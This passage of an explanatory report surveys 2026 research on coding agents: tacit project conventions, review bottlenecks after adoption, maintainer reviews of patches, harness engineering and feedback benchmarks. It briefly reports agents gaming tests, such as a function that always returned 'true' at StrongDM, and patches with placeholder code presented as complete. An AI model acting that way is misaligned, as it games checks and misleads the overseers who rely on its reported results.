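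In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly tested how agents handle undocumented knowledge, using programming tasks from specialised AI projects with many unwritten conventions. One task was to complete a search system that converts texts into lists of numbers and looks for texts whose numbers resemble those of the user's question. The project added a standard phrase to each question before converting it, so the program had to add the same phrase to every stored text. No document mentioned this. One agent left the phrase out, and its program ran without an error but passed none of the tests.

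The researchers tried to recover such conventions by having an agent practise on the project's existing code:

1. They remove the contents of a working function, and the agent rewrites it from a description.
2. A program runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
3. The agent corrects its version, up to three times, and records what it had misunderstood as a short lesson.
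4. The system attaches the lesson to that function and to related code. An agent that later opens the code sees the lesson automatically.

The functions used for practice were different from those in the test. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the agents' success rates were as follows (the second and third are calculated from the reported improvements):

| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
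| The project and the task description | 19.1% |
| Also all the code that the correct solution relies on | about 23% |
| Also an agent's summary of that code | about 24% |
| Lessons from reading the code | 27.5% |
| Lessons from practice | 32.1% |

Practice raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.0% to 42.8%, but Qwen3.6-Plus's only from 26.0% to 27.5%. Two engineers reviewed 75 of the lessons and rated their truthfulness 4.28 out of 5 on average. About a third of the lessons concerned project-specific rules, such as how to calculate a reward when training a model.

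These lessons are ordinary text, so at least some of the knowledge that Jiang and colleagues call tacit can be written down once somebody has discovered it. This counts against the strong claim, though most tasks still failed with the lessons. The remaining failures could be due to knowledge that is hard or impossible to write down, conventions the practice did not uncover, or a lack of skill. To test Naur's claim properly, an experimenter would have to pay a project's veterans to write down and revise everything they could, then see whether capable newcomers still made mistakes the veterans would not.

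Practice also works only where correct code already exists and, like reading the code, it doesn't reveal the reasons for a decision if the code doesn't record them. At the shop, an agent might learn through practice that the ledger rejects a refund without a matching payment, but not why the team removed the queue.

A team also cannot rely on agents to ask for such knowledge. In the search example, the agent never looked for the missing convention, and its reasoning contained no sign that it suspected one. People who know a project well may also not think to mention a convention they follow every day until a newcomer breaks it.

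Making knowledge explicit therefore involves finding it, checking it and keeping it current, as well as writing it down. Even public rules can be expensive to turn into software. According to Han and colleagues, the US government's free tax-filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build, although that covered the whole service and not just translating the rules. Agents can reduce some of this work, as at Meta, where they read every file. But they can't retrieve what an engineer remembers and hasn't written down, and experienced engineers' time is often a company's scarcest resource.

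The software company SAP is trying to collect knowledge as people work. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system that gathers lessons from coding tasks with the contributor's approval, filters out obvious security and privacy risks, and stores the rest as questions and answers for other agents. SAP already uses it, but the researchers have not yet established whether it improves the agents' work.

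Writing down the reason for a decision at the time usually takes much less work than recovering it later. An engineer at the shop could have explained the double-booked sales in one sentence on the day the team removed the queue. But nobody knew then that an agent would propose a new queue three years later. The same engineer probably made dozens of other decisions that week whose reasons no one has needed since.

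## Human review of agent-written code across hundreds of firms

An engineer who remembers why the shop removed its queue can still reject a new one during code review, but only if they have time to read the change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happens to code review when firms adopt coding agents. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The records cover code changes, calendars, staff, use of AI tools, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

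Chen and Stratton revised the paper as more data arrived. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. The November results given here come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Changes unrelated to agents, such as hiring, can raise a firm's output after it adopts them. Chen and Stratton therefore compared firms that adopted agents at different times, a method economists call *staggered difference-in-differences*. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and a similar firm waits until July. Between autumn and spring, the early adopter goes from 100 to 140 pull requests a week, and the late adopter goes from 100 to 110 without agents. Assuming the early adopter would also have gained 10 without agents, their estimated effect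 is the other 30.

Chen and Stratton consider this assumption reasonable because the date of adoption depends heavily on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials. The time these steps take probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to make other changes at the same time, such as introducing stricter review rules. The estimates cover everyone at a firm, including engineers who never used an agent, so the effect on those who did is probably larger.

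### More code than finished work

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks finished | No clear change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). An AI wrote that article, but the paper's abstract confirms that both measures rose. According to the article, reviewers also requested changes to about 25% of pull requests after firms adopted agents, up from 13%.

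A Jira task counts as finished once its code is in use, so finished tasks measure useful output better than lines of code do. If tasks had become larger, a simple count would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average task had grown.

*Pipeline Mag* was describing the August version when it reported in October that firms wrote 30% more code without clearly finishing more work. That version ruled out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%, but the new estimate is 13.7%. The extra five months of data include newer agents, and firms had more time to adjust to them, which may explain the higher estimate. However, the set of firms also changed, so comparing the two versions can't show that agents became more useful. In both versions, code grew much more than finished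 work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap, with AI increasing coding activity far more than software releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes in software production, so more AI output is worth little unless people can do more of the remaining work.

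### A queue for reviewers

A firm can write twice as much code and finish no more work. Suppose its developers submit 40 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 50 reviews. At first, 13% of the pull requests need a second review after corrections, as in the August data. Agents then double the number of pull requests, but the firm still has the same number of reviewers.

| Per week | Before agents | Twice as many pull requests | Twice as many, and 25% need a second review |
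|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Reviews needed | 45 | 90 | 100 |
| Reviews available | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pull requests finished | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| Growth of the backlog | 0 | 36 | 40 |

Doubling the output raises finished work by only 10%, because the reviewers had little spare time. If a quarter of the pull requests need a second review, even that gain disappears. After four weeks, 160 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will take four weeks to get through review.

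Real backlogs can't grow like this for long, because firms respond. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. At the shop, that much extra review would raise the number of finished pull requests from 40 to 57 a week. The main change seems to be in what engineers do with their time. The August version found no significant change in the number of engineers at these firms, although it could not exclude a fall of up to 13.8%.

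### Too much code or poorer drafts

Agents may slow down review because they produce too much code to read or because their drafts need more correction. If there is too much code to read, the firm needs more reviewers. If the drafts are poor, it needs better agents or better checks before a person sees the code.

| Measure | If only the volume rose | If only the quality fell | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
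| Pull requests | More | No change | +35.7% |
| Wait before a review starts | Longer | Longer | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | No change | Longer | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | No change or fewer | More | +38.6% |
| Share sent back for changes | No change or lower | Higher | 13% to 25% (August version) |

Volume clearly rose, but the increase can't explain why reviewers had more to object to in each pull request. The pull requests didn't become much longer either. The August version found no significant change in their size, and dividing the November figure for code by the figure for pull requests gives only about 6% more lines in each. Poorer drafts would explain the extra comments and corrections, and Chen and Stratton's model allows for both a rise in volume and a fall in quality.

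The rise in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, according to *Pipeline Mag*. If a firm's comments rose from 100 to 135 and the tools wrote 23.3% of the 135, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. The tools can't account for the whole rise of 12 percentage points in change requests, because they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, and that would be too few even if they had requested changes on every one.

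Stricter rules could also have increased the number of change requests. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their firm began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. Reviewers who have been through an outage may also send back code they would once have accepted. If many firms reacted this way, the share of code sent back would rise even if the code were as good as before.

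At other firms, the main problem may be the length of pull requests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. In those data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request grew by 154% and review time rose by 91%. Reviewers with more than twice as much to read would need longer even if the code were excellent.

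### What maintainers see that tests do not

Hiding who wrote the code is one way to tell whether AI drafts are poorer or reviewers treat them more strictly. METR (2026) did this with patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with tests for each solution. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged whether they would merge each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

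The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and The Decoder reports that they would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were poorly written, some broke unrelated code, and some did not properly solve the original problem.

METR also mixed in human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, according to LeadDev. METR therefore compared the agents with this 68% rather than a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the agents' results were about half as good as the tests alone had suggested.

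The maintainers did not know which patches came from agents, so distrust of AI can't explain the difference. This is evidence that the agents' drafts were poorer, at least for the models METR tested, which are older than those of late 2026. METR also held first attempts to a high standard. In ordinary work, the reviewer explains what is wrong and the agent can try again, which is slower but may eventually produce a good patch.

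The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so most of these reviews involved small repairs. An architecture decision such as adding a queue usually affects far more code, and its worst effects may appear only during an outage. Tests are less likely to reveal a flaw in such a decision, and a reviewer needs more time to find it.

### A company that had to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that publicly committed in June 2025 to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests.

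The company roughly met its target. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated review also replaced some human review. The researchers conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers rather than by having people review faster.

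At the company with a target for merged pull requests, pull requests written by AI attracted more comments than others but did not go through more rounds of revision. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviews became longer and reviewers asked for more changes. The target may explain the difference, because it gives reviewers a reason to let a doubtful change through.

So far, the share of changes that the company later had to *revert*, or undo, has fallen. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of pull requests per developer was 1.8 times as high as before and the number of reverts was 1.4 times as high, so the share of changes reverted fell by about a fifth.

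A low revert rate is good evidence that most changes did not cause an immediate disaster, but many faults never lead to a revert:

- Developers often repair a fault with a new change. If the shop's new queue books a sale twice, somebody may add a check for duplicates and keep the queue.
- Reverting a design choice may be too expensive once other code, such as the refund screen, depends on it.
- Some faults take a long time to appear, and changes merged in April 2026 had little time to cause trouble before the study ended.
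- The number of pull requests affects the rate. If developers revert ten out of 100, the rate is 10%. If they split the same work into 200 smaller pull requests and still revert ten, it is 5%, although the software is no better.

Splitting work is an obvious way to meet a target for merged pull requests, so it could matter here. The researchers warn against treating the company's stable merge rate as a sign of quality, because a merge is weaker evidence of it once review has become lenient or automatic.

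Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. Woodruff takes this as evidence that reviewers are catching the faults in agents' drafts before they reach customers. That is plausible, since these firms merged more code without a rise in reported bugs. But Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages, and that firms that pay for Jellyfish may be better organised than most.

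### Lighter review in open projects

Public code offers more evidence that review is becoming less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for AI-assisted pull requests and by 54% for the others.

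This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in comments that Chen and Stratton found. They counted comments per pull request, which can rise while comments per line fall if pull requests get longer. The audit study counted only human comments, whereas Chen and Stratton's increase may include many from AI tools.

Agents may not be the direct cause, since people also commented less on code without visible AI. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers whose projects had started using agents with 228 whose projects had no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Developers in the projects with agents also wrote 76.8% longer pull request descriptions and tested slightly more. Some of the comparison developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, but the similar change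 in their reviews is still evidence against the idea that adopting agents by itself makes a team careless.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most of the open-source pull requests that people had made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who had done little previous work on the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For architecture, newcomers' changes need more scrutiny than core members' changes, because a newcomer is less likely to know which boundaries matter and an agent may not know either.

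### Reviewers need to know the code

Hiring is a slow way to fix a shortage of reviewers, because a good reviewer has to know the system. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. On the project of the junior engineer they interviewed, only one senior engineer could approve changes, and had time for the junior's work about once a week. An agent that wrote a hundred changes in that week would not have helped the project much, because the same engineer would have had to approve them. Often only one or two people in a company know a given component as well as group A knew Naur's compiler, and they need time to pass that knowledge on.

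Chen and Stratton used their model to estimate how faster review would affect software output. If review continues at its present pace, they project that output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding, they project a rise of 341.4%. These figures are rough guesses, because the model is based on the past few years and agents will probably be very different in the period it projects. Still, the gap is large enough to give any company a strong reason to speed up review.

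Woodruff worries about how companies will reduce the time reviewers spend. Smaller changes and better tests can do this, but so can a rule that approves more changes automatically. Either approach shortens the time to approval, so a manager who tracks only that number can't tell which one the company used.

### Agents that review agents

In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform. In a LeadDev survey from November 2026, 47% of respondents said that agents review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of review software paid for the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common this is.

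There is less evidence on what these reviewers catch than on how many companies use them. In an audit of a coding benchmark, OpenAI compared an agent-based process for finding faulty tasks with the judgments of human reviewers. The agents found the same broad kinds of fault but missed many cases. Human reviewers identified tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based process. The audit covered tasks and tests rather than new code, but code reviewers also have to spot inadequate tests.

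Faros AI found simpler mistakes when it reviewed its own AI judge's verdicts on agents' patches. In 12% of the cases it analysed, the patch had a mechanical fault, such as a broken import or a junk file. In another 9%, the patch was unfinished, for example with placeholder code presented as complete. The judge had accepted these patches, although a careful human reader could have seen the faults in the change itself.

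A review can also make code worse if the author follows bad advice. This may have happened in Sagenschneider's experiment, where the finished programs passed all their tests less often with an AI reviewer than without one. The agents in that experiment could not run the full test suite after each revision. A company that lets its agents do so should have this problem less often.

A reviewing agent is more useful if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the agent that wrote the code. The same model with the same files may repeat a mistaken assumption, though a fresh session can still catch slips such as a forgotten import. A different model may catch more, and so may an agent with information the original agent lacked, such as the firm's record of past failures.

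For the shop's queue, a capable agent could check whether the ledger detects duplicate messages and whether the code handles an outage, which would save a human reviewer considerable time. The engineer who remembers the double-booked sales still has to see the pull request, but will find it more easily if agents have already dealt with the other 79 pull requests that week.

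## What architects want to keep in human hands, and what feedback adds

If agents can design, write and review most of a system, companies have to decide what people should still do. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion of this question with 22 people at EuroPLoP in July 2026. EuroPLoP is a conference in Germany on reusable software designs.

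Of the eighteen participants who filled in a questionnaire, twelve had academic jobs and six worked in industry. Their median experience was 14 years in software development and five in architecture. Only two rated themselves experts in AI tools, and six rated themselves novices. One conference session can show what a group of experienced people believes, but not which practices work best. Participants who teach or practise architecture may also be biased towards thinking that the work requires humans.

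### What they delegate and what they keep

Participants often had AI write architecture decision records and gather the context that agents need. They also used it to suggest alternatives, look for security threats, document old systems and build prototypes. One participant discussed with Claude whether a component should become a separate service, and Claude agreed that it should and then split it off. Several participants got better results when they first wrote a detailed plan, and one builds the first feature or two by hand so that the agent has an example to copy.

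The group largely agreed that people should keep three tasks:

- making the final architecture decision, after AI has helped to prepare the options;
- being accountable for the result;
- writing the rules that both developers and agents must follow.

One participant's team keeps its rules in a document that only people may edit, because it has to be short and precise. On OpenAI's team, engineers settled the principles but Codex wrote the linters that enforce them, so deciding the rules may matter more than who writes them.

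Architects who keep the final decision can still make a poor one. One participant argued that an architect who accepts a working proposal from an AI may never find out how many other solutions there were. Similarly, few of the pairs who designed the bicycle app with a chatbot asked for a second version.

### How much oversight a decision needs

The group judged the need for human oversight by a decision's *criticality*, which combines uncertainty with how hard the decision would be to change later. Participants gave no formula for combining the two, but criticality is easy to judge for two invented decisions at the online shop.

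| | Which library prints the receipts? | One ledger for all countries, or one for each? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low: several libraries would do, and a test shows whether a receipt prints correctly | High: the shop doesn't yet know which countries it will enter or what their tax offices will require |
| Cost of change | Low: only one function uses the library | High: years of accounts, refunds and reports will depend on the choice |
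| Oversight | The agent chooses and automatic tests check the result | A person decides and questions the assumptions behind each option |

A decision that is easy to change can still do harm. The rule for rounding prices may be one line of code, but a mistake in it could overcharge thousands of customers before anyone noticed. Participants considered potential harm separately from ease of change. They were more cautious when a mistake could affect many users, and more relaxed when they could estimate how far the damage would spread.

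The test's result also depends on who applies it. A new queue looks routine to an agent or a new employee who has never heard of the double-booked sales. Either somebody who knows the system's history has to help sort the decisions, or the shop needs a list of changes that always go to a person.

### Building the harness

The participants expected much of the remaining engineering work to go into the harness, which here means everything that surrounds the model and governs its work. Van Heesch and colleagues call this work *harness engineering*. It includes collecting company standards, choosing what an agent reads before it starts, setting up automatic checks and recording what agents do. The idea came mainly from one vocal participant, but the others took it up, and OpenAI's team uses the same term.

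Harness engineering includes more than testing an architecture. A linter can reject code in which the payment service writes directly to the ledger's storage. The harness contains that linter, but it also determines whether the agent is given the rule beforehand and what happens after the rejection.

When people describe an application to an AI and never think about its structure, one participant remarked, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". Suppose the shop's marketing staff ask an agent for a page that counts vouchers. If the harness supplies a standard database and keeps new programs away from the ledger, its builder has already made two architecture decisions for them. A bad decision in the harness can spread to every program the company builds with it. The remark is slightly overstated, though, because an agent still makes many choices that the harness leaves open.

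Nobody in the group knew how to check the quality of a harness. Companies judge it by the resulting code, but good code may be due to an easy task or a strong model. Experimenters can partly solve this by comparing harnesses on the same model and tasks. In one such comparison, in *ANCHOR*, a model followed nearly twice as many rules in one harness as in another.

A company could also plant violations in its code and count how many the checks catch. This would test only the rules somebody thought of, and wouldn't show whether those rules were still right. If the shop replaces its ledger with one that detects duplicates, a ban on queues may no longer make sense, yet the check enforcing the ban would still pass.

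### Cognitive debt

*Technical debt* is the later cost of shortcuts in code. One participant used *cognitive debt* for a similar loss in people, who stop understanding their own system because they have accepted an AI's decisions without thinking them through. Van Heesch and colleagues suggest that this happens in three ways:

1. People accept a decision because it sounds plausible, without understanding the reasons for it.
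2. They do think about it, but so briefly that they soon forget it.
3. The agent asks for approval so often that they agree out of habit, as many people do with cookie banners. The researchers call this *fly-by approval*.

Suppose an agent asks a shop engineer for permission forty times in one afternoon. The thirty-first request is to change how the ledger identifies payments, and the engineer approves it like the rest. When duplicates appear months later, nobody remembers agreeing to the change.

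The researchers inferred the three mechanisms from the discussion and did not measure them. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, the typical reviewer began approving twice as many without comment. Fly-by approval could explain this, but so could careful reviewers having no objections. A better test would be to ask engineers, some weeks later, to explain both decisions they had made and decisions they had only approved.

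Better documentation is only a partial remedy. Writing decision records was one of the tasks participants most often gave to AI, and an agent can write a complete record of a decision that no person has thought about. The reasons are then recorded, but the company may have nobody who can use them when circumstances change. Naur had the same worry about programs whose teams have dissolved.

However, people don't have to understand every part of a system. One participant was content not to know how a component worked internally if it was well contained and its behavior could be measured from outside. Cognitive debt is more serious in decisions that affect many components at once, like the one about ledgers for different countries.

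### Training architects to work with agents

Participants disagreed about how far to protect their own skills. Some avoided AI for certain tasks to keep the ability to do them, while others saw no point in doing what a machine could do. One recommended following aviation's example, where pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot. Another worried that junior developers now ask an AI instead of a senior colleague, which cuts off one of the ways people pass on experience.

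The International Software Architecture Qualification Board (iSAQB), which certifies architects, has a course on working with agents. iSAQB (2026) recommends 20.5 hours over at least three days, including 5.5 hours of exercises. The longest part, at 4.5 hours, covers giving agents architectural knowledge, and another 3.5 hours cover harnesses and other controls. The course also teaches architects to practise without AI and to take responsibility for any agent-written code they push.

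The focus group wanted universities to keep teaching programming, operating systems and networks, but to teach fewer programming languages. The time saved could go to precise specification, quality assurance and harness engineering. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) likewise recommends more teaching on checking software and on how people work with agents.

A curriculum sets goals, so it isn't evidence that its graduates get better designs from agents. Participants in the iSAQB course are also expected to have practical experience, so the course can't replace the early years in which juniors used to learn from senior colleagues.

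### Missing context and accountability

Participants gave two main reasons for keeping people in charge, and only one depends on the limits of today's agents. That reason is that an AI doesn't know a team's skills or a company's goals. InfoQ's *Where Architects Sit in the Era of AI* goes further and argues that no AI can infer things like office politics or which specialists are available. But the shop can tell an agent that its two engineers have never run a queue. This reason weakens as companies write more down and agents get better at searching and asking questions. Any objection based on agents' lack of design skill also weakens as agents improve.

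People would still want a human to be accountable even if a model designed better than any architect. One participant, who took a legal view, said, "I need one human who is accountable and who I can punish." Customers whom the shop had charged twice would want somebody to answer for the mistake.

Whoever is accountable therefore needs the authority to stop a change and enough information to know when to do so. Without both, they would be blamed for failures they had no way to prevent. A person still doesn't have to make every decision. The shop's owner already answers for the work of accountants and suppliers without being able to check all of it.

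Some participants doubted that one person could be accountable for a very large system run by AI. They thought either the AI company could pay for the damage or the firm could employ enough people to oversee the system properly. If AI companies accepted that liability, there would also be less reason for every customer to have a human architect.

### The case for delegating design as well

Some developers have already stopped reading the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People instead supply specifications and *scenarios*, which describe what a user is trying to do. Ordinary tests had not been enough, because agents found shortcuts such as a function that always returned "true". The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the code, and estimates the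 share of runs that would satisfy a user.

The team also had to test against other companies' services, so it built working copies of six of them, including Slack and Jira. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and try failures that would be too dangerous on the real services.

When nobody reads the code, agents make most of the design choices inside it. At the shop, such a system could switch off a copy of the ledger, restart it and check whether any sale appeared twice. This might find the old fault more reliably than a tired engineer reading a pull request. If agents also ran the queue, the engineers' inexperience would matter less. But somebody would still have to think of the scenario and decide how far the accounts may lag behind the sales. McCarthy gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

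The method also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no person at StrongDM reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the copied service used in the test. Responsibility would then have to fall on the people who designed the process.

Even iSAQB, the architects' own training body, treats part of the human role as temporary. It calls explicit controls on agents a "sinking" investment, which companies should reduce as agents learn to enforce the rules themselves. It also teaches that the list of tasks reserved for people may change. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) expects people to engineer the process that builds software instead of the software itself, if agents become reliable enough.

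In the early cases, people have handed over only part of the work. The expert in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) read little of the code that agents wrote for a product now in use, but he designed its main abstractions, clarified the requirements and checked the results. At the warehouse company Element Logic, six engineers and their agents rebuilt the core of a platform in four days, according to Software Architecture Gathering's *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026). Automatic AI checks replaced most human review. The system worked with a simulated warehouse, but the speaker reports architecture debt and doubts about whether it was ready for production.

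We can't tell from these cases what future models will need. A useful experiment would have agents build the same system with and without an architect's decisions, then make a year's worth of changes to both versions.

### What feedback adds while an agent works

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, shows that users objected to an agent's output in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in only about 3%. Two benchmarks from June 2026 tested how agents handle such exchanges, both using a language model to play the user.

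In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave agents two versions of 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks. In one, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, commented on the agent's plan, inspected its files and revealed the remaining requirements step by step. The researchers modelled this user on the terse, demanding developers who were most common in the real sessions. Both versions used the same final tests.

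| Model | Tasks solved, all requirements at the start | Tasks solved, requirements in stages | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The table shows the disadvantage of learning requirements late, but it doesn't measure the benefit of feedback. Measuring that would also have required agents that got the vague request and no replies. Some indirect evidence suggests that the replies helped. Most agents' code covered more of the goals as the user's comments came in, and for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 it eventually addressed more than 90% of them on average. However, Sonnet 4.6 scored the code, including its own.

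Yet most of these programs failed the tests. GPT-5.5 classified the faults in 287 failed runs. About a third of its labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent forgot. Only about 12% were for requirements that the user never mentioned. Feedback had mostly given the agents the information they needed, but they did not use all of it correctly.

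In one task, the user asked the agent for a way to carry several streams of data over one network connection and left the details to it. Once the agent had built this, the user demanded particular settings, counters and a different function for opening a stream. Other programs would depend on all of these, so each correction changed part of the architecture. An engineer who already knows of such a requirement should state it before the agent starts.

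A more thorough reviewer didn't clearly help. As the simulated user, GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's files several times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Among the agents, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 as the user and 22.7% with Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 solved slightly fewer with GPT-5.5 as the user. With 75 tasks per run, differences of this size may be due to chance.

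Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, used real sessions more directly. They selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recordings, choosing tasks whose code they could restore and whose results they could check. They gave the simulated user the original user's goals, and it intervened only when the new agent's work required it. The researchers added up these interventions, counting each correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Every model attempted each task twice.

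| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Average correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Better agents needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models, but even the best agent needed some on a typical task. The correlation doesn't show how much the corrections helped, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct and is also more likely to fail. The study also had no runs without feedback for comparison.

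Four people compared recordings of the real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But a simulated user can sound real and still react wrongly. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. With a realistic simulated user, the version that avoided them should usually do better, judged by both its success and the number of messages it needed.

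It won only 55.6% of the comparisons with the *SWE-Together* user and 50.6% with the *SWE-INTERACT* user, neither reliably better than chance. The *SWE-Together* user was often too passive. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Kim and colleagues were comparing these users with their own, which reached 66.3%, and had adapted the *SWE-INTERACT* user to their tasks. Even so, the correction scores are only a rough guide to how much work a real engineer would have to do.

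They also replayed 58 tasks with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals, and the simulated user sent an average of 6.4 messages after the opening request. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where no request depended on what happened during the work, but fourth on the other 23. Carrying out a clear brief and responding to new demands may therefore be partly separate skills, although each model attempted each task only once.
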